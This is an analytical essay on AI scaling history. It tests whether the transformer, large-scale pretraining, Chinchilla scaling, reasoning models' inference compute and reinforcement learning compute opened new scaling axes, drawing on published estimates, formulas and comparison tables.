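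The size of the gain also depends on how the researchers measured it. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Models trained on a 2020 collection that included code, patents and legal opinions scored lower than those trained on the 2019 one, probably because much of the 2020 text had little to do with the questions. Part of the gain from data may therefore come from text that more closely matches the benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate of data gains, drawn from the literature, was at most a factor of 3, although they accept that newer collections could matter more. Ho and colleagues couldn't separate better data from better use of the same data.

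Companies also pay experts to write examples, and they use large models to generate training text for smaller ones. Byrnes takes the billions of dollars they spend on expert data as a sign that it works. Expert examples contain new information, but a model can learn from them by predicting the next word, as it would from any other document. They fail the test as strictly worded, just as another million labelled bird photographs would. That wording may be too narrow, because a step-by-step solution that nobody would otherwise have written down can teach a model something it could not learn from any amount of existing text.

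### From labels to compute

When each task needs its own labelled examples, a small dataset soon limits what a larger model can learn. Pretraining removed much of this limit, so developers could make good use of far more compute. This change came about because models could apply what they learned from text to other tasks, which made text more valuable. Text had already been cheap for years.

Compute was already a limit on language modelling in 2017, since the task needed no labels. Hestness and colleagues used about 50 years of processor time across their experiments and still ran short of compute for their largest datasets. Pretraining then made compute a limit on other language tasks too.

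Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train language models grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, with an especially sharp rise around 2018 and 2019. They attribute 57% of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3 to larger models, 36% to more data, and about 7% to algorithms. However, their method assumes that an algorithm's gain doesn't depend on scale, so it counts any benefit that only a transformer could have gained from the extra compute as a benefit of scale.

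These figures show where the resources went and what the growth achieved. They don't show what another dollar spent on labels in 2017 or 2019 would have bought, which the scarcity test ideally requires. The Chinchilla correction then increased demand for text, bringing the limits of the supply closer. At 10^23 operations, it recommends 15 times as much text as Kaplan's rule does.

### Did either open a new scaling axis?

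GPT-3 is good evidence that pretraining was a break. OpenAI trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the largest took more than a thousand times as much compute as the smallest. Performance rose with size on most of several dozen language tasks, from translation to answering factual questions, although a few tasks barely improved. Before pretraining, extra compute without extra labels would have improved performance on such tasks much less. Pretraining made it possible to improve by adding unlabelled text and the compute to process it, which had hardly been an option for these tasks before.

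The transformer's case is harder to decide, because LSTMs also improve steadily as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10^25 training operations to match the transformer they project for 1.3 × 10^22. That is close to Epoch AI's rough estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4o, so a rich developer could in principle have trained such an LSTM within a year or so of 2023. If the fitted curves continued to hold, matching larger transformers with LSTMs would soon become unaffordable.

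Operation counts also leave out how easily training can be spread across chips. An LSTM has to finish one position before it starts the next, so adding chips doesn't speed up its training as easily. An LSTM run of 4 × 10^25 operations might have been affordable but taken far too long. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could understate the transformer's value as a way to make productive use of compute. If so, the transformer wasn't the axis itself but helped to open it.

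### Verdict on each event

Each column compares an advance with the method it replaced: the transformer with LSTMs, pretraining with separate training on labels, and Chinchilla scaling with Kaplan's rule.

| Test | Transformer (2017) | Large-scale pretraining (2018–2020) | Chinchilla scaling (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scaling axis | Undecided | Pass | Fail |
| Different returns exponent | Probable pass | Undecided, with no matched curves | Fail |
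| New training signal | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Changed scarce input | Fail | Probable pass | Fail |

Pretraining has the stronger claim to be a paradigm break. A forecaster predicting scores on language tasks from the number of labelled examples would have had to add unlabelled text and a great deal of compute as inputs. The transformer made compute more productive, which a forecaster could have allowed for by fitting a steeper curve to the same input. The two reinforced each other. Without pretraining, few tasks would have justified training runs large enough for the transformer's steeper curve to matter much, and the transformer let pretraining runs achieve more.

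### Why a change in the exponent is hard to recognise early

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the LSTM and the modern transformer cross at around 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM would have looked better. This crossing lies well outside the range they tested, but other researchers have found that older networks can be more efficient at small scales. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a laboratory that screens ideas on small models would discard those algorithms.

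Hestness and colleagues recommended screening designs on small datasets to save money. If all designs share an exponent, the one that does best on a small dataset will also do best on a large one. They warned only that the dataset must be large enough for the power law to hold. If exponents differ, the advice fails even when researchers heed that warning, because two curves can both follow power laws and still cross later.

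The transformer already had a large advantage at modest scales, but results at those scales didn't show how fast the advantage would grow. The 7.9-fold gain at 10^15 operations could have been a constant multiplier. To find out, a researcher in 2017 would have had to repeat the comparison with far more compute and retune the LSTM at each size, when most of the field was losing interest in LSTMs.

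The Chinchilla correction took two years to find for similar reasons. Byrnes points out that Kaplan's error made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs with different combinations of model size and amount of text.

Josephson and Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI might improve, disagree about how much this slows discovery. Josephson argues that confirming the most valuable advances takes large amounts of compute, which favours the richest companies. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a leading company's "small" experiment may now use hundreds of advanced chips, which could be enough to reveal a gain that grows with scale.

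Forethought adds that such gains become easier to notice as compute grows. If the transformer had not been discovered until 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten an LSTM by a hundredfold. In that case the delay would last only until ordinary experiments reached the scale where the gain is obvious.

The signal test can give an answer much sooner. In 2018, OpenAI trained a single small model with and without unlabelled text, which was enough to show that pretraining supplied information the labels did not. The experiment couldn't show how far the gains would extend, but it identified a new input before anyone had paid to scale it up.

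## Do reasoning models make inference compute a new scaling axis?

Reasoning models give better answers when they use more compute on each question. This inference compute counts as a new scaling axis only if the steady gains from it are new, continue over at least a hundredfold increase in compute, cover several kinds of task and could not feasibly have come from more pretraining.

### Ways to spend more on one question

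*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) sorts the methods for using more inference compute into three groups. The first extends a single chain of thought. The second samples many complete answers and chooses among them. The third, search, scores several unfinished solutions and continues the most promising ones.

A reasoning model can be made to think for longer with a very simple method that *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls budget forcing. The model produces a special token when it finishes thinking. Software blocks that token and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues and may re-examine its work. The software can also insert the token early to save compute. With this control, s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, scored higher when it thought for longer.

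For repeated attempts, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, and a 99.9% chance in 64. If it solves the problem only 0.1% of the time, it has a 6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts.

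The operator also has to recognise the successful attempt. In programming, automatic tests can identify it. Elsewhere, the operator can choose the most common answer (majority voting) or have another model score the candidates. Voting works only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one.

### Why longer answers did little for ordinary models

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a study for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) measured several ways of exchanging training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. They had to leave out chain of thought because it was usually either on or off. Users could ask a model to work step by step, which often helped, but could not reliably get ten times as much useful reasoning.

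The likely reason is that ordinary models had little training in noticing and fixing their own mistakes, so extra text tended to build on what they had already written. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which asking a model to revise its own answers often did not help.

Majority voting did little better on hard problems. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high school students. GPT-4o scored 9.3% with one answer per problem and 13.4% with a majority vote among 64 answers, so using 64 times as much compute raised its score by about four points. OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4% with one answer and 83.3% with a majority vote among 64.

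### Search in games, and the exchange rate

Game-playing programs have used inference compute this way for decades. A chess program examines possible moves and the replies to them, and it generally plays better when it has time to examine more. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system, trains a neural network by playing against itself and then uses the network to guide a search.

Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero agents to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed an agent to play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

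Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiment and found that the rate at which training and search can replace each other depends on the standard of play. For weak agents, reducing training tenfold required slightly more than 40 times as much search. Near perfect play, increasing training fortyfold reduced the search needed by a factor of only about 13. At perfect play, training could no longer replace search, because a larger network could not reach that level without it.

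They found similar trade-offs in language models that write programs. AlphaCode, a 2022 DeepMind system, could sample up to a million programs for one problem. When it could submit only ten of them, about 28 times as much inference compute replaced a tenfold increase in training, and further samples eventually stopped helping. They estimated that with unlimited automatic tests, a millionfold increase in inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training. They had low confidence in that figure because they had extended their curve over twice the range of the data. Results on easier mathematics problems had also flattened out.

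*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model with one 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute. The small model, which could use more compute on each problem, sometimes did better, but only on problems it already solved some of the time. The paper also found that choosing the method according to a problem's difficulty was more than four times as efficient as always sampling many answers and keeping the best-scoring one.

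*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent estimate that includes reasoning models. It compares the best models at different levels of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for the others. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The ratio in inference compute is probably lower still, because models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use fewer operations per token.

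| Task | Saving in training compute | Extra inference needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 10× | 15× | Jones |
| Hex, weak play | 10× | Slightly over 40× | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Programming, ten submissions | 10× | 28× | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Programming, unlimited tests | 1,000× | 1,000,000× (extrapolated) | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| GPQA Diamond | 10× | 14× (in tokens) | Ruiloba Portilla |

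The rates for a tenfold saving are fairly close, considering how different the systems are. They also weaken the claim that reasoning models introduced a new input. Language models were already gaining from enormous numbers of attempts in 2022 when tests could pick out the successes. They lacked a way to turn more compute into a much better answer when nobody could check the result.

### What reasoning training added

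OpenAI published two charts with o1-preview in September 2024. One shows o1's accuracy on AIME rising smoothly with the logarithm of the compute it used to answer, and the other shows a similar rise with reinforcement learning compute. Both charts report accuracy on the model's first answer, so the gains didn't come from a checker choosing among attempts. OpenAI gave no amounts of compute, so the charts can't show whether the gains continued over a hundredfold increase in compute.

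In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much of the improvement came from longer chains of thought. Like Ho and Berg, he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its presumed base model. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it produced, which gave roughly a straight line, with the base model's score slightly below it. Ord attributed this gap to the training itself, since it is the difference between the two models' scores at the same output length. He attributed the rest of the improvement, the rise along the line, to longer chains of thought.

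| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the hardest part of a set of competition problems, the reasoning model gained 28 points with chains up to 30 times as long, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase in length.

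Ho and Berg had credited about half of the improvement to training. But they acknowledged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off. Part of this gain therefore came from longer answers, and Ord's method corrects for that. His straight lines can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%, but he reports that S-shaped curves still leave the training gap much smaller than the gain from length. The estimate covers only one pair of models from one company.

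The shares also depend on the order of the two steps. Ord in effect trains the model first and then lengthens its chains. If he had lengthened the base model's answers first, that step would probably have added little, and he would have attributed most of the gain to training. Anthropic therefore could not have obtained the 82% by letting the older model write more. Longer chains began to help because the model had learned to use them, which is the kind of change that the axis test is meant to identify.

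### Where the returns flatten

Thirtyfold is short of the hundredfold range that the test requires, and some models stop improving sooner. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested s1-32B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size on 60 AIME problems, with thinking budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. Each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points, so the fall may be partly noise, but neither model improved with the last 4,000 tokens.

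This limit varies between models. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that scores levelled off in every period. On most benchmarks, scores peaked at larger budgets in later periods. The gain per extra token showed no consistent trend, so newer models mostly started higher and kept improving for longer.

Scaling inference compute further takes more than one long chain of reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with multiple chains on 456 hard competitive programming problems, using a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. In each thread, the model wrote a solution, checked it eight times, and revised it if any check found a fault, for up to 16 rounds. The full system ran 16 threads in parallel and submitted the solution that had passed the most checks.

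A single attempt used about 60,000 tokens and solved 34% of the problems. Repeated revision in one thread raised this to 49% at 160,000 tokens and 55% at 500,000, where it levelled off. Sixteen threads reached 61% with 7.6 million tokens. Token use therefore rose about 127-fold, which meets the threshold, but the returns fell sharply. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about 23 percentage points up to 500,000 tokens and about 5 beyond that.

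Independent attempts were less efficient than revision, solving 45% of the problems at 160,000 tokens. Much of the difficulty was in recognising good solutions. In one experiment with eight attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 54% of the problems, but the model's own checks picked a correct one for only 48%. The full system did about as well as 16 ordinary attempts would have with a perfect checker. Those attempts would have taken about 1 million tokens, so without such a checker the same result took roughly seven times as many tokens.

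Revision also has a limit, because a model can get stuck on a set of answers. Rance and colleagues ran three revision methods with three openly available models on mathematics and game problems. In 53.8% of the runs, the model settled within four steps on a set of answers it was unlikely to leave. This does no harm if the answers are right. But when two runs on the same question both got stuck, in 15.4% of cases one run's set contained only wrong answers while the other's included a right one.

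Choosing a model at random for each step made early sticking 21.2 percentage points less common. The mixed group also found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more problems than independent attempts did. But it abandoned correct answers more often, so its final accuracy improved, by about 2 points, only when the researchers balanced the mixing against greater use of the strongest model. A group of models can therefore find correct answers to a wider range of problems, at least when the models are fairly small. Neither this study nor Zhang and colleagues' tested agents that divide a large project among themselves.

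### Which tasks benefit

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute report the widest measurements in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual amounts. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets in cybersecurity, research-level mathematics and computer terminal tasks, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. Newer models usually gained more from the largest budgets. Returns were weaker on the remaining benchmarks, apparently HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering.

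These budgets are not directly comparable with the length of a chain of thought, because they include everything the model reads and because the main experiment capped the reasoning in each step at 16,000 tokens. The extra compute therefore went into more steps, with tools and repeated submissions. In one version of the experiment, the software told the model whether each submission was correct and stopped at the first success. That measures performance with a perfect checker, which few real users have. In the other version, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. Results differed most between the two versions on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The cybersecurity results all come from runs with the checker, and the mathematics benchmark had only 12 problems.

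Even so, gains in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity meet the requirement for gains on several kinds of task, though they are less general than the gains from pretraining. OpenAI reported that people preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing and language tasks. Voting among 64 answers raised o1's score by only 0.7 points on GPQA Diamond, compared with 8.9 on AIME, perhaps because a model that doesn't know a fact can give the same wrong answer every time. Villalobos and Atkinson likewise expected inference compute to be a poor substitute for training compute on tasks that need specific factual knowledge.

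Ruiloba Portilla also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. He suggests that the tau2-bench problems were easy enough for the smaller model to benefit from extra tokens, while the harder benchmarks favoured the larger model.

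### Could more pretraining have bought the same result?

For the first reasoning models, it probably could, since the tenfold gain that Ho and Berg estimated was soon within the largest companies' reach.

If 14 to 40 times as much inference compute replaces a tenfold increase in training compute, a hundredfold increase in inference replaces roughly an 18-fold to 53-fold increase in training. Starting from Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4o, a training run that much larger would take between 7 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 operations, more than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. If the largest training runs continued to grow fourfold a year, they would grow by that much in two to three years, though text for such a run might be harder to find than chips. The calculation assumes that the exchange rate holds over the whole hundredfold range, whereas Villalobos and Atkinson expected most exchanges to work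 over only one or two orders of magnitude.

Inference compute doesn't fully replace training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Many of these models were also newer and had better algorithms, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of training compute. But the larger of two models released on the same day also scored higher at every budget, so the best results seem to need both kinds of compute.

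Inference compute passes the axis test when reasoning models are compared with GPT-4o as of late 2024, though only narrowly on range. This result applies to problems that reward sustained reasoning, and it would weaken if much larger pretraining runs became routine. Reasoning models would fail the test if the old method were AlphaZero, or AlphaCode with unlimited tests, because those systems already improved steadily with more inference compute.

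## How much does more reinforcement learning compute return?

Reinforcement learning compute is a second candidate for a new scaling axis. Developers use it once, during training, whereas longer chains of thought require more compute every time someone uses the model. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed accuracy rising with both kinds of compute, but at different rates.

### Half the slope

In October 2025, Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, measured the two slopes on those charts, each of which covers about a hundredfold range of compute. With 100 times as much inference compute, accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold is two tenfold steps, so

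inference: (80 − 20) / 2 = 30 points per tenfold increase

reinforcement learning: (66 − 33) / 2 = 16.5 points per tenfold increase

Ord describes the reinforcement learning slope as almost exactly half the inference slope, which would make it 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the 60-point rise that took 100 times as much inference compute would take four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, or 10,000 times as much. At 16.5 points, it would take about 4,300 times as much, so a small difference in reading the chart cuts the estimate by more than half.

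A chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, covers a wider range of compute. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold increase is roughly half of a tenfold one, as his rule predicts. He found the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5, but he had no figure for GPT-5's training compute, so this comparison supports the rule only if OpenAI again raised reinforcement learning compute tenfold.

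He then extended the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. He took this to be equivalent to about 1,000 times as much inference compute, and therefore to a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate between pretraining and inference. Jones's rate for Hex, 15 times as much inference for every tenfold increase in pretraining, would give about 225 times as much inference and 50,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Villalobos and Atkinson's 28-fold rate for programming would give about 600,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

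Such poor returns didn't matter while companies spent little on reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only about 9% to the total cost of training. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached this point. Ord thought the other leading companies were close, and that cheap scaling would end after one more tenfold increase. A month later, his revised version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowed for a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

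### Points per tenfold and the returns exponent

Ord's slope counts the points gained with each tenfold increase in compute. The returns exponent measures something else, the proportion of the removable error that disappears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows how to find it by subtracting the error floor and taking logarithms of both sides:

log(L − E) = log A − α log C

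The exponent is how steeply this line falls. A score that climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute has no single exponent. Suppose accuracy rises by 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute and the error floor is zero. When accuracy rises from 20% to 35%, the error falls from 80% to 65%, and the exponent is 0.09. When accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, the error falls from 30% to 15%, and the exponent is 0.30. If a tenth of the problems were impossible to solve, the removable error over that 70% to 85% range would fall from 20% to 5%, and the exponent would be 0.60.

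Half the slope therefore doesn't mean half the exponent. Ord's exchange rate is more robust than either of his slopes because it compares how much of each input produces the same rise in score. Stretching or compressing the scoring scale would leave it unchanged if both inputs were measured over the same range of scores, but on the o1 charts the ranges only partly overlap.

Even a perfect exchange rate wouldn't determine the result of the exponent test, because Ord compares two inputs to the same reasoning model rather than a new method with the one it replaced.

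### Objections to the estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that adding inference compute often looks more efficient, but it treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, the charts contain few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Ord's revised paper had partly answered the first objection by reproducing a version of the o1 charts with relative amounts of compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range. The other objections stand, and all the training curves he used come from one company and one mathematics contest.

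Epoch AI also expects the slope to have improved. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, reinforcement learning was a small part of the total cost, so the company had little reason to make it efficient. Better algorithms and more varied training problems may have made the slope steeper since then.

The falling cost of reaching a given level of capability is a good reply to Ord's worry that reasoning models will impose lasting costs on their users. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold each year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of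 small models trained on the output of larger ones. This trend is little evidence about the slope, because reaching the same score at lower cost can shift a curve without making it steeper.

Ord's explanation for the shallow slope has a similar problem. He notes that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does, and he thinks the poor returns are consistent with this. But a constant inefficiency shifts a curve without changing its slope.

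The inefficiency produces a shallower slope only if it grows during training. Longer chains of thought could make it grow. If average chain length increases in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps would then have half that slope when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Developers can limit chain length, so a shallower slope with this cause need not be permanent.

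### An S-shaped curve

The most detailed public measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 problems, and after every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of them 16 times. To the average pass rate R they fitted an S-shaped curve:

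R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. The fits usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise quickly and less predictably.

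In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores stayed close to the curve, which had a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they started both fits at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 1.5 points of each other, so the researchers treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

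| Run | Ceiling (A) | Steepness (B) | GPU-hours to half the gain (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens, not 14,000 | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batches of 2,048, not 768 | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| Code problems, in a run on mathematics and code | 61.5% | 1.09 | 1,675 |

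These curves flatten early. With the standard recipe, training achieves half of the total gain by about 2,500 GPU-hours and almost 99% of it by 25,000. Another tenfold increase in compute would add about 1% of the total gain.

This result can be reconciled with the o3 chart, on which scores rose fairly steadily over a 10,000-fold range, if OpenAI changed its recipe along the way. The chart combines two models, and several S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last, can together look like one long straight climb. If so, the chart's slope reflects how quickly OpenAI's researchers found ways to raise the ceiling, as well as how much compute they used.

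### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Khatri and colleagues first changed one design choice at a time, starting from a basic recipe, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The software that generates a model's attempts and the software that learns from them calculate slightly different probabilities, which distorts training. Doing the last step of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, one of the largest effects of any change.

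Changing the loss function, the formula that converts scored attempts into parameter updates, also raised the ceiling a good deal. Two newer loss functions, CISPO and GSPO, beat the established DAPO. Ignoring problems on which every attempt had the same result raised the ceiling too, as did retiring problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

Other choices mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Three ways of rescaling the rewards performed about equally well. Sending each parameter update to the chips generating attempts as soon as it was ready left fewer chips idle, so the model needed less compute to approach a similar ceiling.

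Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings were all within the margin of error. Even going back to the lower precision or to DAPO hardly lowered the ceiling, though DAPO reached it more slowly. So whether a choice raises the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. They kept the precision fix because it still helped the larger model, and kept CISPO partly because DAPO's ceiling depends on careful tuning.

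Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model raised the ceiling even with the combined recipe, but the first two slowed early progress. With answers of up to 32,000 tokens, the model took more than four times as long to reach half of its eventual gain, so a researcher who stopped early would have chosen the shorter limit. The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

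Epoch AI cited these results to challenge Ord's estimate, noting that performance rises more than twice as steeply with compute under ScaleRL as under GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. The runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, so they can't be used to correct his figure, but they do show that a slope measured on o1 depends partly on o1's training recipe.

### Can a straight line reveal its ceiling?

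Short runs may not reveal a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. After 200 steps, the two formulas fitted the scores almost equally well. When training continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened as the S-curve predicted. Both formulas were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

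The straight lines on OpenAI's charts therefore don't rule out a ceiling just beyond the last point. Neither does the curve for Muse Spark, a model Meta released in April 2026. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported scores rising in a straight line with the logarithm of reinforcement learning steps, but these were scores during training, which are weaker evidence of performance on new problems.

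If a fixed model has a ceiling, developers need to enlarge the model as they add compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that, in reinforcement learning outside language modelling, the best model size follows a power law in training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found a similar rule for pretraining, but the 2026 study does not show that the same numbers apply to language models.

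### What the curves imply for the exponent test

Khatri and colleagues show that at high compute their S-curve turns into an ordinary power law:

R(C) ≈ A − D / C^B

where D is a constant. In this range, B is the returns exponent for the part of the error that more reinforcement learning can remove. It was between 1.6 and 2.5 in their mathematics runs, compared with about 0.15 for compute in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for pretraining.

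This does not count as passing the exponent test, because one exponent describes the share of problems a model fails and the other describes errors in predicting text. The floors are also very different. In the longest run, about 35% of the problems would remain unsolved however long training continued. With a large exponent and a high floor, gains come quickly and then stop.

The formula is more useful for classifying improvements within reinforcement learning. Lowering only C_mid shifts the curve, changing B alters the exponent, and changing A moves the floor.

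One of the comparisons comes close to a proper exponent test. When Khatri and colleagues gave all the runs in the removal experiment the same ceiling, B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. With those values, CISPO's compute-equivalent gain over DAPO would grow by a factor of about 1.4 with each tenfold increase in CISPO's compute. They found it difficult to estimate the error in B, so the difference may not be real. The comparison is also between two versions of reinforcement learning, while the question for reasoning models is whether reinforcement learning itself has a growing advantage over more pretraining.

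Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied that question with chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, showed them examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores rose more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute when models had been pretrained on more games. The correlation between this gain and the logarithm of the pretraining data was 0.84. Larger models also gained slightly more per tenfold increase.

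The best division of compute also changed with the budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. The paper's fitted formula, extended across model sizes, gives a best share of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for one with 680 million.

These results suggest that the gain from reinforcement learning depends on scale. Forethought had expected this but knew of no measurements. The evidence is still indirect, because Shen and colleagues didn't calculate how much pretraining alone would have been needed to match each result. The advantage appears mainly when the model gets a single attempt per puzzle. With 16 attempts, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. A check with a 1-billion-parameter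 language model trained on mathematical text showed the same link between pretraining and the reinforcement learning slope, but at only one model size.

The exponent test therefore remains undecided for reinforcement learning, though some evidence favours a pass. For the axis test, the o3 chart covers a 10,000-fold range, well beyond the required hundredfold, but only for mathematics. The curves for code come from much smaller runs. Reinforcement learning compute probably counts as an axis for these kinds of problems if developers also improve the recipe and enlarge the model. If they increase only the compute, the returns run out too soon for it to count.

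### When the fast growth would end

In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI forecast that growth in reinforcement learning compute would probably have to slow by 2026. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1, using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning. He assumed that this compute would keep growing tenfold every three to five months until it reached the scale of the largest training runs. After that, it could grow only as fast as those runs, about fourfold a year.

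The starting level of reinforcement learning compute was uncertain because few companies had published figures. He used an estimate of 6 × 10^23 operations for the reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's R1, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Khatri and colleagues give only 3.75% for R1-Zero, a related DeepSeek model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10^23 operations, less than 1% of its pretraining compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. Those two models had first learned from reasoning written by stronger models, so their figures were weak evidence of what a leading company would need. The largest training runs used more than 10^26 operations, at least 170 times the estimate for R1. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would reach that level in about seven to eleven months.

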